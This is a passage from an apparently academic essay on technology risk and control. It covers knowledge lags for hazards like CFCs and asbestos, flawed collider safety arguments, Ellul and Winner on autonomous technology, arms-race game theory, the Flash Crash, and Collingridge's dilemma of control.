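| CFCs and ozone | Late 1920s | 1974 | Treaty in 1987 | About 45 years | 13 years |
| Asbestos | Late 1870s | 1898 | European ban agreed in 1999 | About 20 years | About 100 years |
| DES | 1940s | 1971 | American warning in 1971 | About 25 years | Less than a year |
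| Global warming | Nineteenth century | 1896 (mechanism), 1979 (committee estimate) | Convention in 1992, after which emissions rose | Depends on what counts as knowing | At least several decades |

These figures depend on when we consider people to have learned of a harm. If they learned about ozone loss when they observed the hole in 1985, rather than when Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974, the action lag shrinks from thirteen years to two and the knowledge lag grows by eleven. Manufacturers have an obvious interest in the later date. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays in 1978, seven years before that date.

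The case histories cannot show how often knowledge comes late, because the editors chose hazards for which the response had been slow. Hindsight also makes early warnings look clearer than they were. The inspector's report of 1898 stands out now because she was right, but an official at the time would have had to distinguish it from other warnings that turned out to be wrong.

### Why rare catastrophes are hard to learn about

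Doctors learned about the dangers of X-rays from thousands of people injured by them. Nobody can learn about the end of the world this way, and even smaller catastrophes provide few cases to study.

A long period without a disaster is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a disaster has a 3% chance of happening in any year, there is still about a 5% chance of a century without one (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A century without a disaster is therefore good reason to reject yearly chances above about 3%, but not much lower ones. Rejecting a yearly chance of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million years without a disaster.

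With so few cases, well-informed people can disagree widely. Clancy compares forecasts of the dangers of biotechnology made by experts and by "superforecasters", people with a good record in forecasting tournaments. He estimates that the experts' figures imply a yearly risk of human extinction about 140 times higher than the superforecasters' figures do. Both groups had heard of engineered viruses, so they disagreed because the risk was uncertain, not because they were unaware of it.

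Survival also distorts the evidence, because people can only look back on a history that someone survived. If some natural process destroyed most inhabited planets, the inhabitants of the rest would all find that their own planet had survived, and might wrongly conclude that the process was harmless. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed that this weakened an argument for the safety of particle colliders. They corrected for it by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late.

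### The collider debate and flawed safety arguments

Particle colliders smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, near New York, in 2000, some people feared that it could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars.

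One group calculated that the chance of rapid catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and said it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent points out that this doesn't follow. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and 50 million × 2 in 100 million is 1, so the calculation didn't rule out a high chance of destroying the Earth in that time. The other group at first said that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Both figures were upper limits, not estimates of the actual risk, but with six billion people alive, even the limit of 2 in 100 million allowed for an average of 120 deaths.

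After Kent's criticism, the second group withdrew its reassuring descriptions and said that the theoretical arguments against strangelets were enough on their own. Kent thinks this position may be defensible, but as far as he knew, Brookhaven did not seek new authorisation based on the revised case.

Ord and his co-authors raised a more general problem. A safety report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, but the argument may contain a mistake. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

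*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*).

Here *P*(*X*|*A*) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first term is almost exactly one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

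A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw in a scientific argument is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 scientific papers would be retracted if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the best journals. They distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. One of the strangelet arguments had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of error overall.

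The formula changes the lowest risk estimates the most. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), on how courts should handle such cases, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that his reasoning was mistaken must have been vastly greater.

One objection is that an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than calculated. Ord and his co-authors reply that when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower. Another objection is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They answer that without any mechanism connecting the pencil to disaster, holding on to it is just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it. They also allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90% chance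 that it is, and that readers should accept the report's figure, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million, or 100 times that figure.

The main difficulty is estimating *P*(*X*|not *A*), the probability of a catastrophe if the safety argument is unsound. A collider may be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the Brookhaven argument after the machine had run for five years, yet their corrected limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year, was lower than the earlier ones. But at Bikini, the lithium-7 reaction missing from the calculations made the explosion much larger than predicted. Two cases are not enough to establish a rate, and Ord and his co-authors accept that people have very little idea what number to use.

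Their practical advice, to rely on several independent arguments because all of them would have to fail, does not depend on knowing this number. A 2008 study took this approach to the question of whether the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The study argued first that any such black hole would evaporate. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would have produced similar black holes that became trapped in the Earth long ago without destroying it. If that argument also failed, black holes of this kind would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

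### Which catastrophes fit Jonas's argument

Jonas is most clearly right about harms that arise through an unfamiliar mechanism, outside the science used to develop the technology. Predicting ozone loss and nuclear winter required knowledge of the upper atmosphere that refrigerant chemists and bomb designers did not need for their work. This lag in knowledge is especially dangerous if the harm also builds up unnoticed or happens all at once.

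He is less convincing about new devices that do harm in familiar ways. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on the regulation of environmental and safety hazards, argues that even a disruptive invention "does not disrupt the periodic table". Engineers who know what a new factory will burn can predict much of what its chimney will emit. Regulators have often acted late on such hazards and then caught up. The article counts this as success only if nature is resilient enough not to collapse in the meantime, so a long action lag can be as dangerous as ignorance.

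Physicists examined the dangers of colliders and atmospheric ignition before they ran the machines or exploded the bomb, so these cases do not show a knowledge lag. Biologists did something similar with recombinant DNA in the 1970s. In such cases, Jonas's argument applies to how confident people should be in the scientists' conclusions. For the reasons von Neumann and Ihde gave, his pessimism is easier to defend when the harm depends on how people and governments will respond to a technology.

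Even where Jonas is right about the lag, it doesn't follow that people should avoid every technology whose effects they do not fully understand. A ban on CFCs in 1930 would have protected the ozone layer, but it would also have kept ammonia and sulphur dioxide in kitchens, and nobody then had a reason to think this was the better choice. Without a ban, chemists could still have asked where the gas would go and started measuring it, since they knew that CFCs were extremely stable and that refrigerators leak. The British scientist James Lovelock did this in the early 1970s, using a detector he had invented in the 1950s, and his results led Rowland to take up the question.

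## Is technological development beyond anyone's control?

Learning of a danger early is useful only if someone can then change how the technology develops. Defenders of the autonomous technology thesis doubt that anyone can. They give different reasons: people always pick the most efficient method, people don't pay attention to what they are choosing, or people fear what their rivals will do if they hold back.

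Van de Poel (2020), in *Three philosophical perspectives on the relation between technology and society*, sorts the wider field into three views:

- **Autonomous force.** Technology develops according to its own laws and determines how society changes.
- **Human construct.** People shape technologies by their interests and values, and could have shaped them differently.
- **Co-evolution.** Technology and society change each other. Some developments are very hard to steer, and new technologies keep having effects that nobody expected.

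The autonomous-force view claims that nobody can stop a technology from arriving and that its effects are fixed. A person could accept either claim without the other. Perhaps nobody can stop a device from arriving, but people can still decide what to do with it. Ihde's examples of devices with several uses count against fixed effects, but they don't show that anyone could have prevented the devices. Optimists can hold the autonomous-force view too. Van de Poel mentions American advertisers of the early 1900s, who told the public that the latest advances brought social progress. They agreed with Ellul that people had no choice, but they thought the result was good.

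### Ellul on efficiency

Ellul's best-known book came out in French in 1954 and in English in 1964, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, reconstructs its argument about choice. As Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People take broad ends such as health or happiness as settled and stop discussing them.
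2. They then look only for the best means, and "best" comes to mean most efficient.
3. Measurement shows which means is most efficient.
4. Whoever makes the decision only records that result, which a machine could do equally well.
5. Therefore people no longer choose the direction of technical change, even when they seem to.

Ellul also thought that nobody can direct technology as a whole. Techniques depend on one another, so a change in one forces changes in many others, but each specialist understands only a small part of the system. A minister who wanted to redirect a country's technology would have to master engineering, economics, law and psychology.

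Step 3 is doubtful, because a method is efficient only by some measure, and somebody has to choose that measure. If Franssen's comparison of design with voting holds, there is often no single best option. Ellul himself writes that people drop an excellent method when it proves less efficient "from another point of view".

Winner answers on Ellul's behalf that the available instruments determine which measure is used. American college entrance tests could measure only what a student could show by filling in squares with a pencil. Teachers and students adapted to the tests, and an official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests didn't require it. So a measure can change what people value. People can also revise the measure, as the College Board, which runs the tests, did when it added an essay to its main test in 2005 and dropped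 it in 2021.

The history in Ellul's *The Technological Society* also fits badly with the idea that technology follows its own laws. Ellul describes earlier societies that kept techniques within limits. Medieval guilds regulated tools, Roman lawyers used as few legal forms as possible, and craftsmen tried to improve their skill more than their equipment. He attributes the change to people's interests. The French state developed techniques from the time of the Revolution because they gave it power over its enemies. Manufacturers wanted profit. James Watt had a working steam engine but was ruined until the businessman Matthew Boulton saw that it could make money. Workers still demanded in 1848 that machinery be suppressed. They accepted it after Marx told them that machines could free them, and after daily life began to improve.

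Ellul can reply that technology became autonomous only later, once everyone had been won over. But in that case his evidence shows very wide agreement, and people can change their minds.

Heidegger thought that mastering technology was the wrong aim. He held that modern technology makes everything, including other people, appear as a resource, and that the wish to master technology is part of the same way of seeing things.

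### Winner on drift

Winner's own explanation is that people rarely look ahead, though they could have foreseen many of the effects they call unintended. For example, they could have measured the rising noise in cities and limited it before it damaged people's health. Nobody wanted the noise, but nobody planned to prevent it. He thinks modern societies normally expect a new technology to do more than its makers intended, welcome the good surprises and put up with the bad ones. In 1977 he called this "voluntary determinism".

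*The Whale and the Reactor* (Winner, 1986) rejects technological determinism as "much too strong" because it leaves out the real choices people have. Winner prefers the term "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. He writes that people sign a series of social contracts and learn the terms afterwards. Television's developers did not intend it to be a babysitter, and a 1930s forecast that Americans would watch seven hours a day would have seemed absurd. Any viewer can switch off a set, but that does little to change television's place in a culture where everyone else talks about it.

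He also describes "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to the means they have. The need to travel becomes the need for a car, and then for the roads, fuel and repair shops that a car requires. Large organisations do something similar on purpose. An electricity company or car maker depends on many suppliers and customers, any of whom could upset its plans, so it tries to control them and may end up shaping the demand it was supposed to serve.

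Winner's claim about drift describes how people usually behave, and it allows that they could behave differently, so Van de Poel counts him among those who see technology as a human construct. The computer scientists whom Do and colleagues interviewed fit Winner's description well. But Winner doubts that more studies would solve the problem. People whom a technology will harm often don't know it until the harm has happened, and by then they can only ask for compensation. He also complains that technology assessors tend to treat the change as settled and study only how others will have to adapt. He may be right about many assessments, though not about the constructive kind that Dutch researchers developed later.

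### A race that neither side wants

Rivals can lose control even if they foresee everything. Suppose that countries A and B can each hold back from developing a dangerous weapon or race to build it. The table gives both countries' scores for each outcome, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and score 1, though each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

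Businesses can face the same problem. *When humans using the IT artifact becomes IT using the human artifact* (Demetis and Lee, 2017) describes an 825-mile cable laid through mountains and under rivers between Chicago and New York to make share trading 3 milliseconds faster. Traders then invested in microwave links to save another millisecond. The fastest firm can exploit small price differences before the others, so each firm has a reason to pay for speed, even if most would probably be better off if none did.

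Inspection can change the result. Suppose that inspectors have a probability *q* of discovering a secret race early enough for the other side to catch up, in which case both score 1. A country that cheats on a restrained rival now expects

4(1 − *q*) + 1*q* = 4 − 3*q*.

If *q* is above 1/3, this is less than the 3 it would get by holding back, so inspectors don't need to catch every cheat.

They do not remove the danger of a race, however. With *q* = 0.5, a country that holds back while its rival cheats expects only 0.5, and it would have scored 1 by racing from the start. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the rival will too. Let *p* be the probability it gives to that. Holding back is better if

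3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) > 2.5*p* + 1(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 0.5. If inspectors catch 90% of cheats, *p* need only be above about 0.06. Without inspectors, no amount of trust would be enough, because racing pays best even against a rival who is certain to hold back.

An enforceable agreement can make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. If every country that races loses 2 points as a penalty, racing scores 2 against a restrained rival and −1 against a racing one, while holding back scores 3 and 0. But no court can reliably collect this penalty from states, so other countries would have to impose it, for example by restricting trade.

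These conclusions depend on the scores. If a race would probably cause a catastrophe, worth −5 to each country, then A should hold back when B races, because 0 is better than −5. If the weapon would endanger even a country that had it alone, the score for racing alone might fall from 4 to below the 3 for shared restraint, and neither country would have a reason to race while the other held back. People who disagree about whether a race is inevitable may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is and how much the winner gains. A government can also cause the race it fears. In the version with inspectors, if A wrongly expects B to race, A will race, which gives B good reason to race as well.

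### Bicycles and dams

Social constructivists reply to Ellul with histories of technologies that could have turned out differently. The best-known is a study of the bicycle by the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In the 1870s and 1880s the usual bicycle had a huge front wheel with the pedals fixed to it, which made it fast but liable to throw the rider over the handlebars. Athletic young men enjoyed the risk, but many women and older men thought the machine unsafe, and some manufacturers began to build lower ones for them, with a chain driving the back wheel. Air-filled tyres appeared in 1888 as a way to reduce vibration, which didn't interest racing cyclists until riders began to win races on them. By the end of the century the low bicycle with air tyres had replaced the high one.

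The groups of users wanted different things, so there was no single "best bicycle" for engineers to find. Ellul could answer that speed eventually decided the matter. Air tyres won races because they were faster, and no group of users had decided that they would be faster. Van de Poel makes a related criticism of Bijker's model, which seems to give technical feasibility no independent role.

The case also doesn't show that anybody controlled how the bicycle developed. Many people influenced it, but none of them chose the final result. The same is true of the race in the table, where both governments decide freely and get an outcome that neither wants. A constructivist can thus refute the claim that technology follows its own laws without showing that anyone controls its development.

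Thomas Hughes, an American historian who studied electric power networks, took a position between Ellul and the constructivists. He held that society shapes a young technical system more than the system shapes society, but that the system gains influence as it grows. It acquires trained staff, expensive equipment and customers, which keep it developing in the same direction. Hughes called this "momentum", which is similar to what others call entrenchment.

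One of his examples is a dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama. The American government began building it during the First World War to power the manufacture of explosives, but the war ended before the dam was finished. It was too valuable to abandon, so people looked for other uses for it, and in 1933 it became part of a public programme to develop the whole Tennessee Valley. Politicians no longer had much choice about whether to have a dam, but they argued for more than a decade about who should own it and what it should do.

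Van de Poel prefers co-evolution and cites momentum in support of it. He thinks it combines the insights of the other two views and describes technological change better, though he admits that this is hard to demonstrate. That may be partly because co-evolution fits both success and failure in steering a technology, unless somebody says in advance which to expect.

Van de Poel finds all three views in talk about artificial intelligence. Optimists call AI inescapable and urge governments to spend heavily before competitors do, which he says helps make the prediction come true. Pessimists, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned in 2014 that AI could end mankind, also tend to treat AI as something that develops on its own. A European expert group took the human-construct view in 2019, listing principles for designers that included fairness and the prevention of harm. Van de Poel thinks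 such principles are more useful than general warnings, but fears that their supporters underestimate both military competition and surprises. Drawing on the co-evolution view, he proposes introducing AI gradually through small trials, as doctors do with new drugs. He concedes that this may sound idealistic. A country that expects its rivals to race would have little reason to wait for the trials to finish.

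### Single devices and whole networks

Demetis and Lee argue that designers can control individual devices but not the network the devices form. Once many programs react to one another, the network behaves in ways nobody designed, and people are left to respond to it.

Demetis and Lee give the example of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, which reached a price of $23,698,655.93 on Amazon because two sellers' programs were setting prices in response to each other. It took ten days for anyone to notice and step in. Suppose one program always charges 0.2% less than its rival and the other always charges 27% more. Each round multiplies the price by 0.998 × 1.27, or about 1.27, so a price of $100 passes $20 million after 52 rounds. Neither program contains a mistake, and each would be harmless on its own. Anyone who had seen both rules could have predicted the result with school arithmetic.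 The sellers lacked control because each could see only one rule, so the problem is less mysterious than Demetis and Lee suggest.

Their main case is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. At about 2:32 pm an investment fund began to sell contracts worth $4.1 billion through a program that adjusted its speed to the volume of trading but not to the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and then sold them aggressively. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 998.5 points, then recovered much of the loss within minutes.

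Demetis and Lee write that no individual program was in error and that nobody could identify a specific cause. Both statements are open to doubt. A program that sells billions of dollars' worth of contracts at any price looks poorly designed, whatever the other programs do. Borch also mentions that in 2015 the authorities arrested a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, and accused him of playing a critical role in the crash. How much he contributed is disputed, but deliberate manipulation by one person would not be a property of the network.

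The fall ended after a program at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Demetis and Lee take this as a sign that people now depend on more technology to control technology. They are right, but drivers depend on brakes in the same way. The people who built the pause could not have predicted that day's trades, but they prevented the worst outcome just by deciding how large a fall to allow.

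Demetis and Lee's claim is more plausible for research and industry across the world, which nobody can shut down, than for the market they studied, where the owner of an exchange can stop all trading on it.

### Evidence against the thesis

A single counterexample refutes the thesis if it means that somebody will always develop whatever people can build. In 1958 Edward Teller and the American Atomic Energy Commission proposed to dig a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosions. The method worked in a 1962 test in Nevada, which left a crater about 100 metres deep. But Inupiat villagers near the Alaskan site objected, as did biologists whom the commission had hired to study it, and the commission shelved the plan that year. The United States ended its programme of civil nuclear explosions in 1977 without having dug a harbour or a canal. The Soviet Union carried out more than a hundred such explosions,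 for purposes such as making a reservoir, but stopped after 1988.

Ordinary digging may have been more efficient once people counted the fallout and the protests, as a follower of Ellul might argue. But if "efficient" covers every reason for refusing a technology, no refusal could be evidence against Ellul's claim, and the claim no longer predicts anything. To test it, a historian would have to choose a measure of efficiency first and then look for societies that knowingly kept the less efficient method. The Amish are one candidate, though a small one.

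Testing Winner's claim about drift requires counting cases, because people could make a few careful decisions and still sleepwalk through most technological change. A researcher could sample new technologies and check how often people deciding whether to adopt them examined the wider effects and changed their plans as a result. The sample would have to include rejected technologies, which leave fewer traces than successful ones, so histories of invention tend to make development look more inevitable than it was.

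The race version would be hard to defend if governments often held back when they expected to gain by racing and had no way to check on their rivals. Biological weapons come close to being such a case. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and the 1972 treaty that followed had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly enlarged its own programme, as the scores in the original table would predict. The American decision does not fit those scores, but the government already had nuclear weapons and may have thought it had little to gain from biological ones.

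## Is it always too early or too late to control a technology?

Even a government without rivals can fail to control a technology by acting at the wrong time. Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that there may be no right time, a problem he called the dilemma of control. To avoid a harmful effect, people must foresee it and be able to change the technology that causes it. Early on, they can change the technology but don't know which changes are needed. By the time they know, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

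His example is the car. In 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T, manufacturers could easily have changed how cars worked and governments could have changed how people used them. But nobody could foresee the air pollution, the lead in petrol, the dependence on oil or the effects on social life. By 1980 people knew about all of these, and change had become very hard.

### The dilemma as a formal argument

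Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, notes that Collingridge never set the dilemma out as a formal argument, and reconstructs it in two ways. One version runs roughly as follows:

1. People try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to consequences as they appear.
2. If they try to predict, they fail because the predictions are unreliable.
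3. If they react, they fail because the technology has become too rigid to change.
4. Therefore they fail either way.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But it is stronger than what Collingridge wrote. He said that control is difficult and "not rarely impossible", which allows for some successes, so a single case of successful late control would refute step 3 without refuting him.

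### How a technology becomes entrenched

Collingridge calls the growing rigidity in step 3 entrenchment. One cause is money already spent. Suppose a manufacturer can make a petrol engine for $600 in an existing factory, which cost the equivalent of $300 an engine to build. A better engine would cost $500 to make, plus $300 for a new factory. Someone starting from nothing would choose the better engine, which would cost $800 in total rather than $900. The existing manufacturer has already paid for its factory, so it compares $800 with $600 and keeps making the old engine until the factory wears out.

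Other technologies also come to depend on the first. Refineries, filling stations and garages are of little use without petrol cars. Collingridge emphasised this interdependence most, because changing one developed technology then means changing many others. Drivers and mechanics have skills that a different vehicle might make useless. Oil companies, car workers and people who have bought houses far from any railway would all lose out if driving became harder, so they have reason to resist. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018) adds that effective marketing tied the petrol car to people's values, and that social norms and the car industry shaped each other.

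In 1989 the American economist Brian Arthur showed how a technology can become entrenched without being the best one available. His explanation depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive with each person who adopts it. Suppose half of all buyers prefer petrol cars and half prefer steam cars, and each buyer values the preferred type 10 points more than the other. Each earlier sale of a type also adds 1 point to its value, because it brings more garages and cheaper parts. Once petrol is more than 10 sales ahead, even the buyers who prefer steam choose petrol, and its lead can only grow. If buyers arrive in random order, chance determines which type gets that far ahead, and this takes about 120 sales on average.

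Petrol, steam and electricity competed to power the first cars. Foreman-Peck (1996), in *'Technological lock-in' and the power source for the motor car*, asks whether a minor difference around 1900 could have given today's vehicles another engine. American firms were abandoning steam by 1904. But petrol engines seem to have been improving fastest in the late 1890s, so manufacturers may have backed the most promising type. Either way, petrol cars became entrenched once filling stations and garages had spread.

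Planners can entrench a technology by building extra capacity to avoid shortages. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Energy planners worry more about shortages than about spare capacity, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, which makes the forecast look correct. Saving energy or generating it locally then seems riskier than building another large power station. Collingridge also studied high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Such projects take a long time to build, come in large units and need a lot of capital, so their owners discover mistakes late and pay heavily to correct them.

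### What people can know early

*Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new devices often do harm in familiar ways. So, contrary to step 2, people can foresee some of a technology's harms even when they know little about the technology. In 1908 chemists knew that petrol engines give off carbon monoxide and that it kills people. They could have measured how much each car gave off, but they had no way of knowing how many cars there would be or that exhaust would cause smog. The chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed only in the early 1950s that sunlight turns exhaust gases into the kind of haze that hung over Los Angeles.

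Nobody could have foreseen leaded petrol in 1908, because refiners didn't begin adding lead until 1923. By then people had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1925 the American physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public and the government noticed. Refiners could still have changed course fairly cheaply, yet the United States did not start to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s. One reason, according to Genus and Stirling, is that a single scientist, Robert Kehoe, dominated research on lead in the environment in the 1930s, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Because there was an early warning and an early chance to act, the dilemma of control does not explain this failure.

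A technology's purpose may also be clear before its consequences are. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) argues that even basic research now tends to aim at particular uses, so assessors can question those aims from the start. This helps when people are worried about the intended use, as with a weapon. It would not have helped with CFCs, whose developers only wanted to make refrigerators safer.

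Croy asks how new a technology has to be for step 2 to apply to it. Collingridge counted the car of 1908 as new, but it is less clear whether the electric car of 1990 counts. Forecasters in 1990 could not predict all its effects, but they had more than eighty years' experience of how cars affect cities, so they could predict them much better than anyone could have predicted the effects of the car in 1908.

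### What people can change late

Regulators allowed millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they began to clean up exhaust fumes. In 1970 the United States Congress ordered manufacturers to cut new cars' emissions of carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel by 90% within five years. The manufacturers won several delays and did not meet the full standard until the early 1980s. But from 1975 most new American cars had a catalytic converter, a device that turns much of the exhaust into less harmful gases. Lead ruins these converters, so filling stations also had to sell unleaded petrol. Collingridge was right that changing one technology means changing others, but the change still happened, and it hastened the end of leaded petrol.

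The converter probably succeeded partly because people could keep the same roads, the same driving skills and much the same engine. ACOLA also lists congestion, inactive lives and the land that roads take up among the effects of the car. These have no comparable remedy, because they come from how much people drive and where they live. Carbon dioxide falls in between, because nobody has a practical way to filter it out of a moving car's exhaust, but manufacturers can replace the engine. Electric cars made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024, about a century after American firms gave up on them. How entrenched a technology is thus depends on which of its harms people want to remove and how much else the remedy would disturb.

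Delay can make control easier in some ways. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that advocates of regulation often lose at first. But as the number of cars grows, it becomes harder to claim that their fumes are too minor to matter, and engineers find remedies that cost less than the industry had said. These advantages have to be weighed against the growing costs that Collingridge described.

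People may also know less at a late stage than he supposed. ACOLA reports that almost a third of the new cars Australians bought in 2013 were sport utility vehicles (SUVs), but an estimate showing that small cars were becoming more efficient each year excluded SUVs. Anyone who applied that estimate to all new cars would have misjudged a problem people had known about for decades.

The history of car exhaust refutes step 3 as Croy words it, but it is consistent with Collingridge's own claim that late control is slow and expensive, since people breathed the fumes for decades while they waited for control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* likewise concludes that experience refutes only the extreme claim that nobody can control such risks.

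### Between early and late

In Croy's other version of the argument, the first premise is that a technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or a late stage, when change is expensive. Croy rejects this premise because he thinks that knowledge comes by degrees and that many technologies, perhaps most, are at a point where people can make some reliable predictions about them. Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. In 1908, for example, it was too early to know how the car would affect suburbs but already rather late to choose steam engines for cars.

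The philosopher Asle Kiran also objects to dividing a technology's history into two stages. As Genus and Stirling describe his view, the dilemma suggests a simple choice between designing a technology well at the start and repairing the damage at the end. In practice, people work out what a device is for while developing it and beginning to use it, when they have both some knowledge and some influence. In *Responsible design* (2011), Kiran traces the mistake to the idea that technology and society exist separately and then affect each other. He thinks each helps to define the other. Collingridge had answered a similar criticism in 1985 by saying that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side.

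In *Does responsible innovation presuppose design instrumentalism?*, Kiran (2012) applies the idea to a Dutch project on telecare, which lets health workers look after patients at home remotely. He advises designers not to settle every ethical question through technical requirements, and to leave patients and staff room to decide how to use the equipment. In *Beyond checklists*, Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek (2015) describe effects that designers could easily have missed. Telecare nurses cannot see their patients, so they are less likely to judge them hastily by appearance. Some physicians refused to use the equipment because it transferred part of their responsibility to a telecare centre. A small trial could reveal such effects while designers can still respond, and the physicians' refusal was also a way of influencing the technology.

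This approach works best when effects appear quickly and on a small scale. A trial of CFC refrigerators in a thousand homes would not have revealed the damage CFCs do to the ozone layer.

Sollie, in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*, denies that Collingridge's problem is a dilemma and hopes to address both sides of it. He is right in the strict logical sense, because people can also act between the early and late stages, as Croy argues. But they still often have to give up some ability to change a technology to learn more about it. Sollie treats the lack of information as the central difficulty, but that is only half of the problem. The other half is that an established technology is hard to change even when its effects are known. For example, complete knowledge of what exhaust fumes do would not have made it cheaper to replace every car on the road in 1970.

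One of Sollie's examples of early ignorance is also doubtful. He writes that Alexander Graham Bell could not imagine people using the telephone privately, but in 1878 Bell told investors that wires would run to private dwellings. Sollie's later paper, *Ethics, technology development and uncertainty* (2007), argues that ethical theories about what is right need to be combined with a procedure for deciding under uncertainty. Such a procedure may help people use the middle period well, but only if that period lasts long enough for them to act.

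### An illustration with two rates

Whether there is a useful middle period depends on how fast people learn about the harms compared with how fast the technology becomes entrenched. The following figures are invented to illustrate the point, and do not come from any source or describe any real technology. Suppose that *t* years after a technology appears, the share of its harms that people know about is

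*K*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/10),

and the share of the technology that they can still change cheaply is

*C*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/20).

Suppose also that control works only while both shares are at least one half. *K* rises to one half after 10 × ln 2 (about 7) years, and *C* falls to one half after 20 × ln 2 (about 14) years. Regulators can therefore control the technology only from about year 7 to year 14.

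If a second technology has the two rates swapped, learning is slow and entrenchment is fast. People have discovered only half of the harms by about year 14, but half of the technology can no longer be changed cheaply after about year 7, so there is no year in which control works. Collingridge's argument is correct for this technology and wrong for the first, even though both have unknown harms at the start and become hard to change.

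The result also depends on how much people insist on knowing before they act. If regulators of the second technology will act once they know 20% of the harms, they have a short window between about year 4.5 and year 7. If regulators of the first technology insist on knowing 90%, they have to wait until year 23, which is nine years too late. So two people who agree about both rates may still disagree about whether it is too early or too late to control a technology.

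The illustration treats learning and entrenchment as separate, but they often have the same cause. Many harms become visible only when many people use a technology, and those users also entrench it. If learning depended only on the number of users, slower sales would give people more time to act, but they would know no more at each level of entrenchment. Slower sales help more when a harm takes a long time to appear, as skin cancer did among X-ray workers, because people can learn about it before many others depend on the technology. Collingridge himself mainly advised choosing technologies that stay easy to change, which would make *C* fall more slowly.

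### When values change too

Talking about the "share of harms" that people know assumes they will always agree on what counts as a harm. Kudina and Verbeek (2019) question this in *Ethics from Within*. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small screen, and found people expressing new meanings of privacy. For example, someone who has never minded being visible in a café may object if a stranger at the next table could be filming. Anyone assessing a device early therefore needs to know how it will change people's ideas of privacy as well as what it will do. Kudina and Verbeek propose a modest kind of anticipation, short of full prediction, based on observing how people begin to reinterpret a value when they encounter a new technology.

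Kiran and colleagues give the contraceptive pill as a longer-term example. The pill separated sex from having children, which contributed to a growing acceptance of same-sex relationships. Many people judging by the standards of 1960 would have counted this as a harm, but many of their grandchildren would count it as a benefit.

Changing values make both halves of Collingridge's problem worse. People who assess a technology early don't know which standards later generations will use, and those who assess it later may use standards that the technology helped to form. If people who grew up with heavy traffic don't object to it, that is weak evidence that it does them no harm. But some standards change less than others. People have revised their ideas about privacy and gender roles much more than their view that being poisoned is bad, so this difficulty matters less for carbon monoxide than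 for Google Glass.

### The pacing problem

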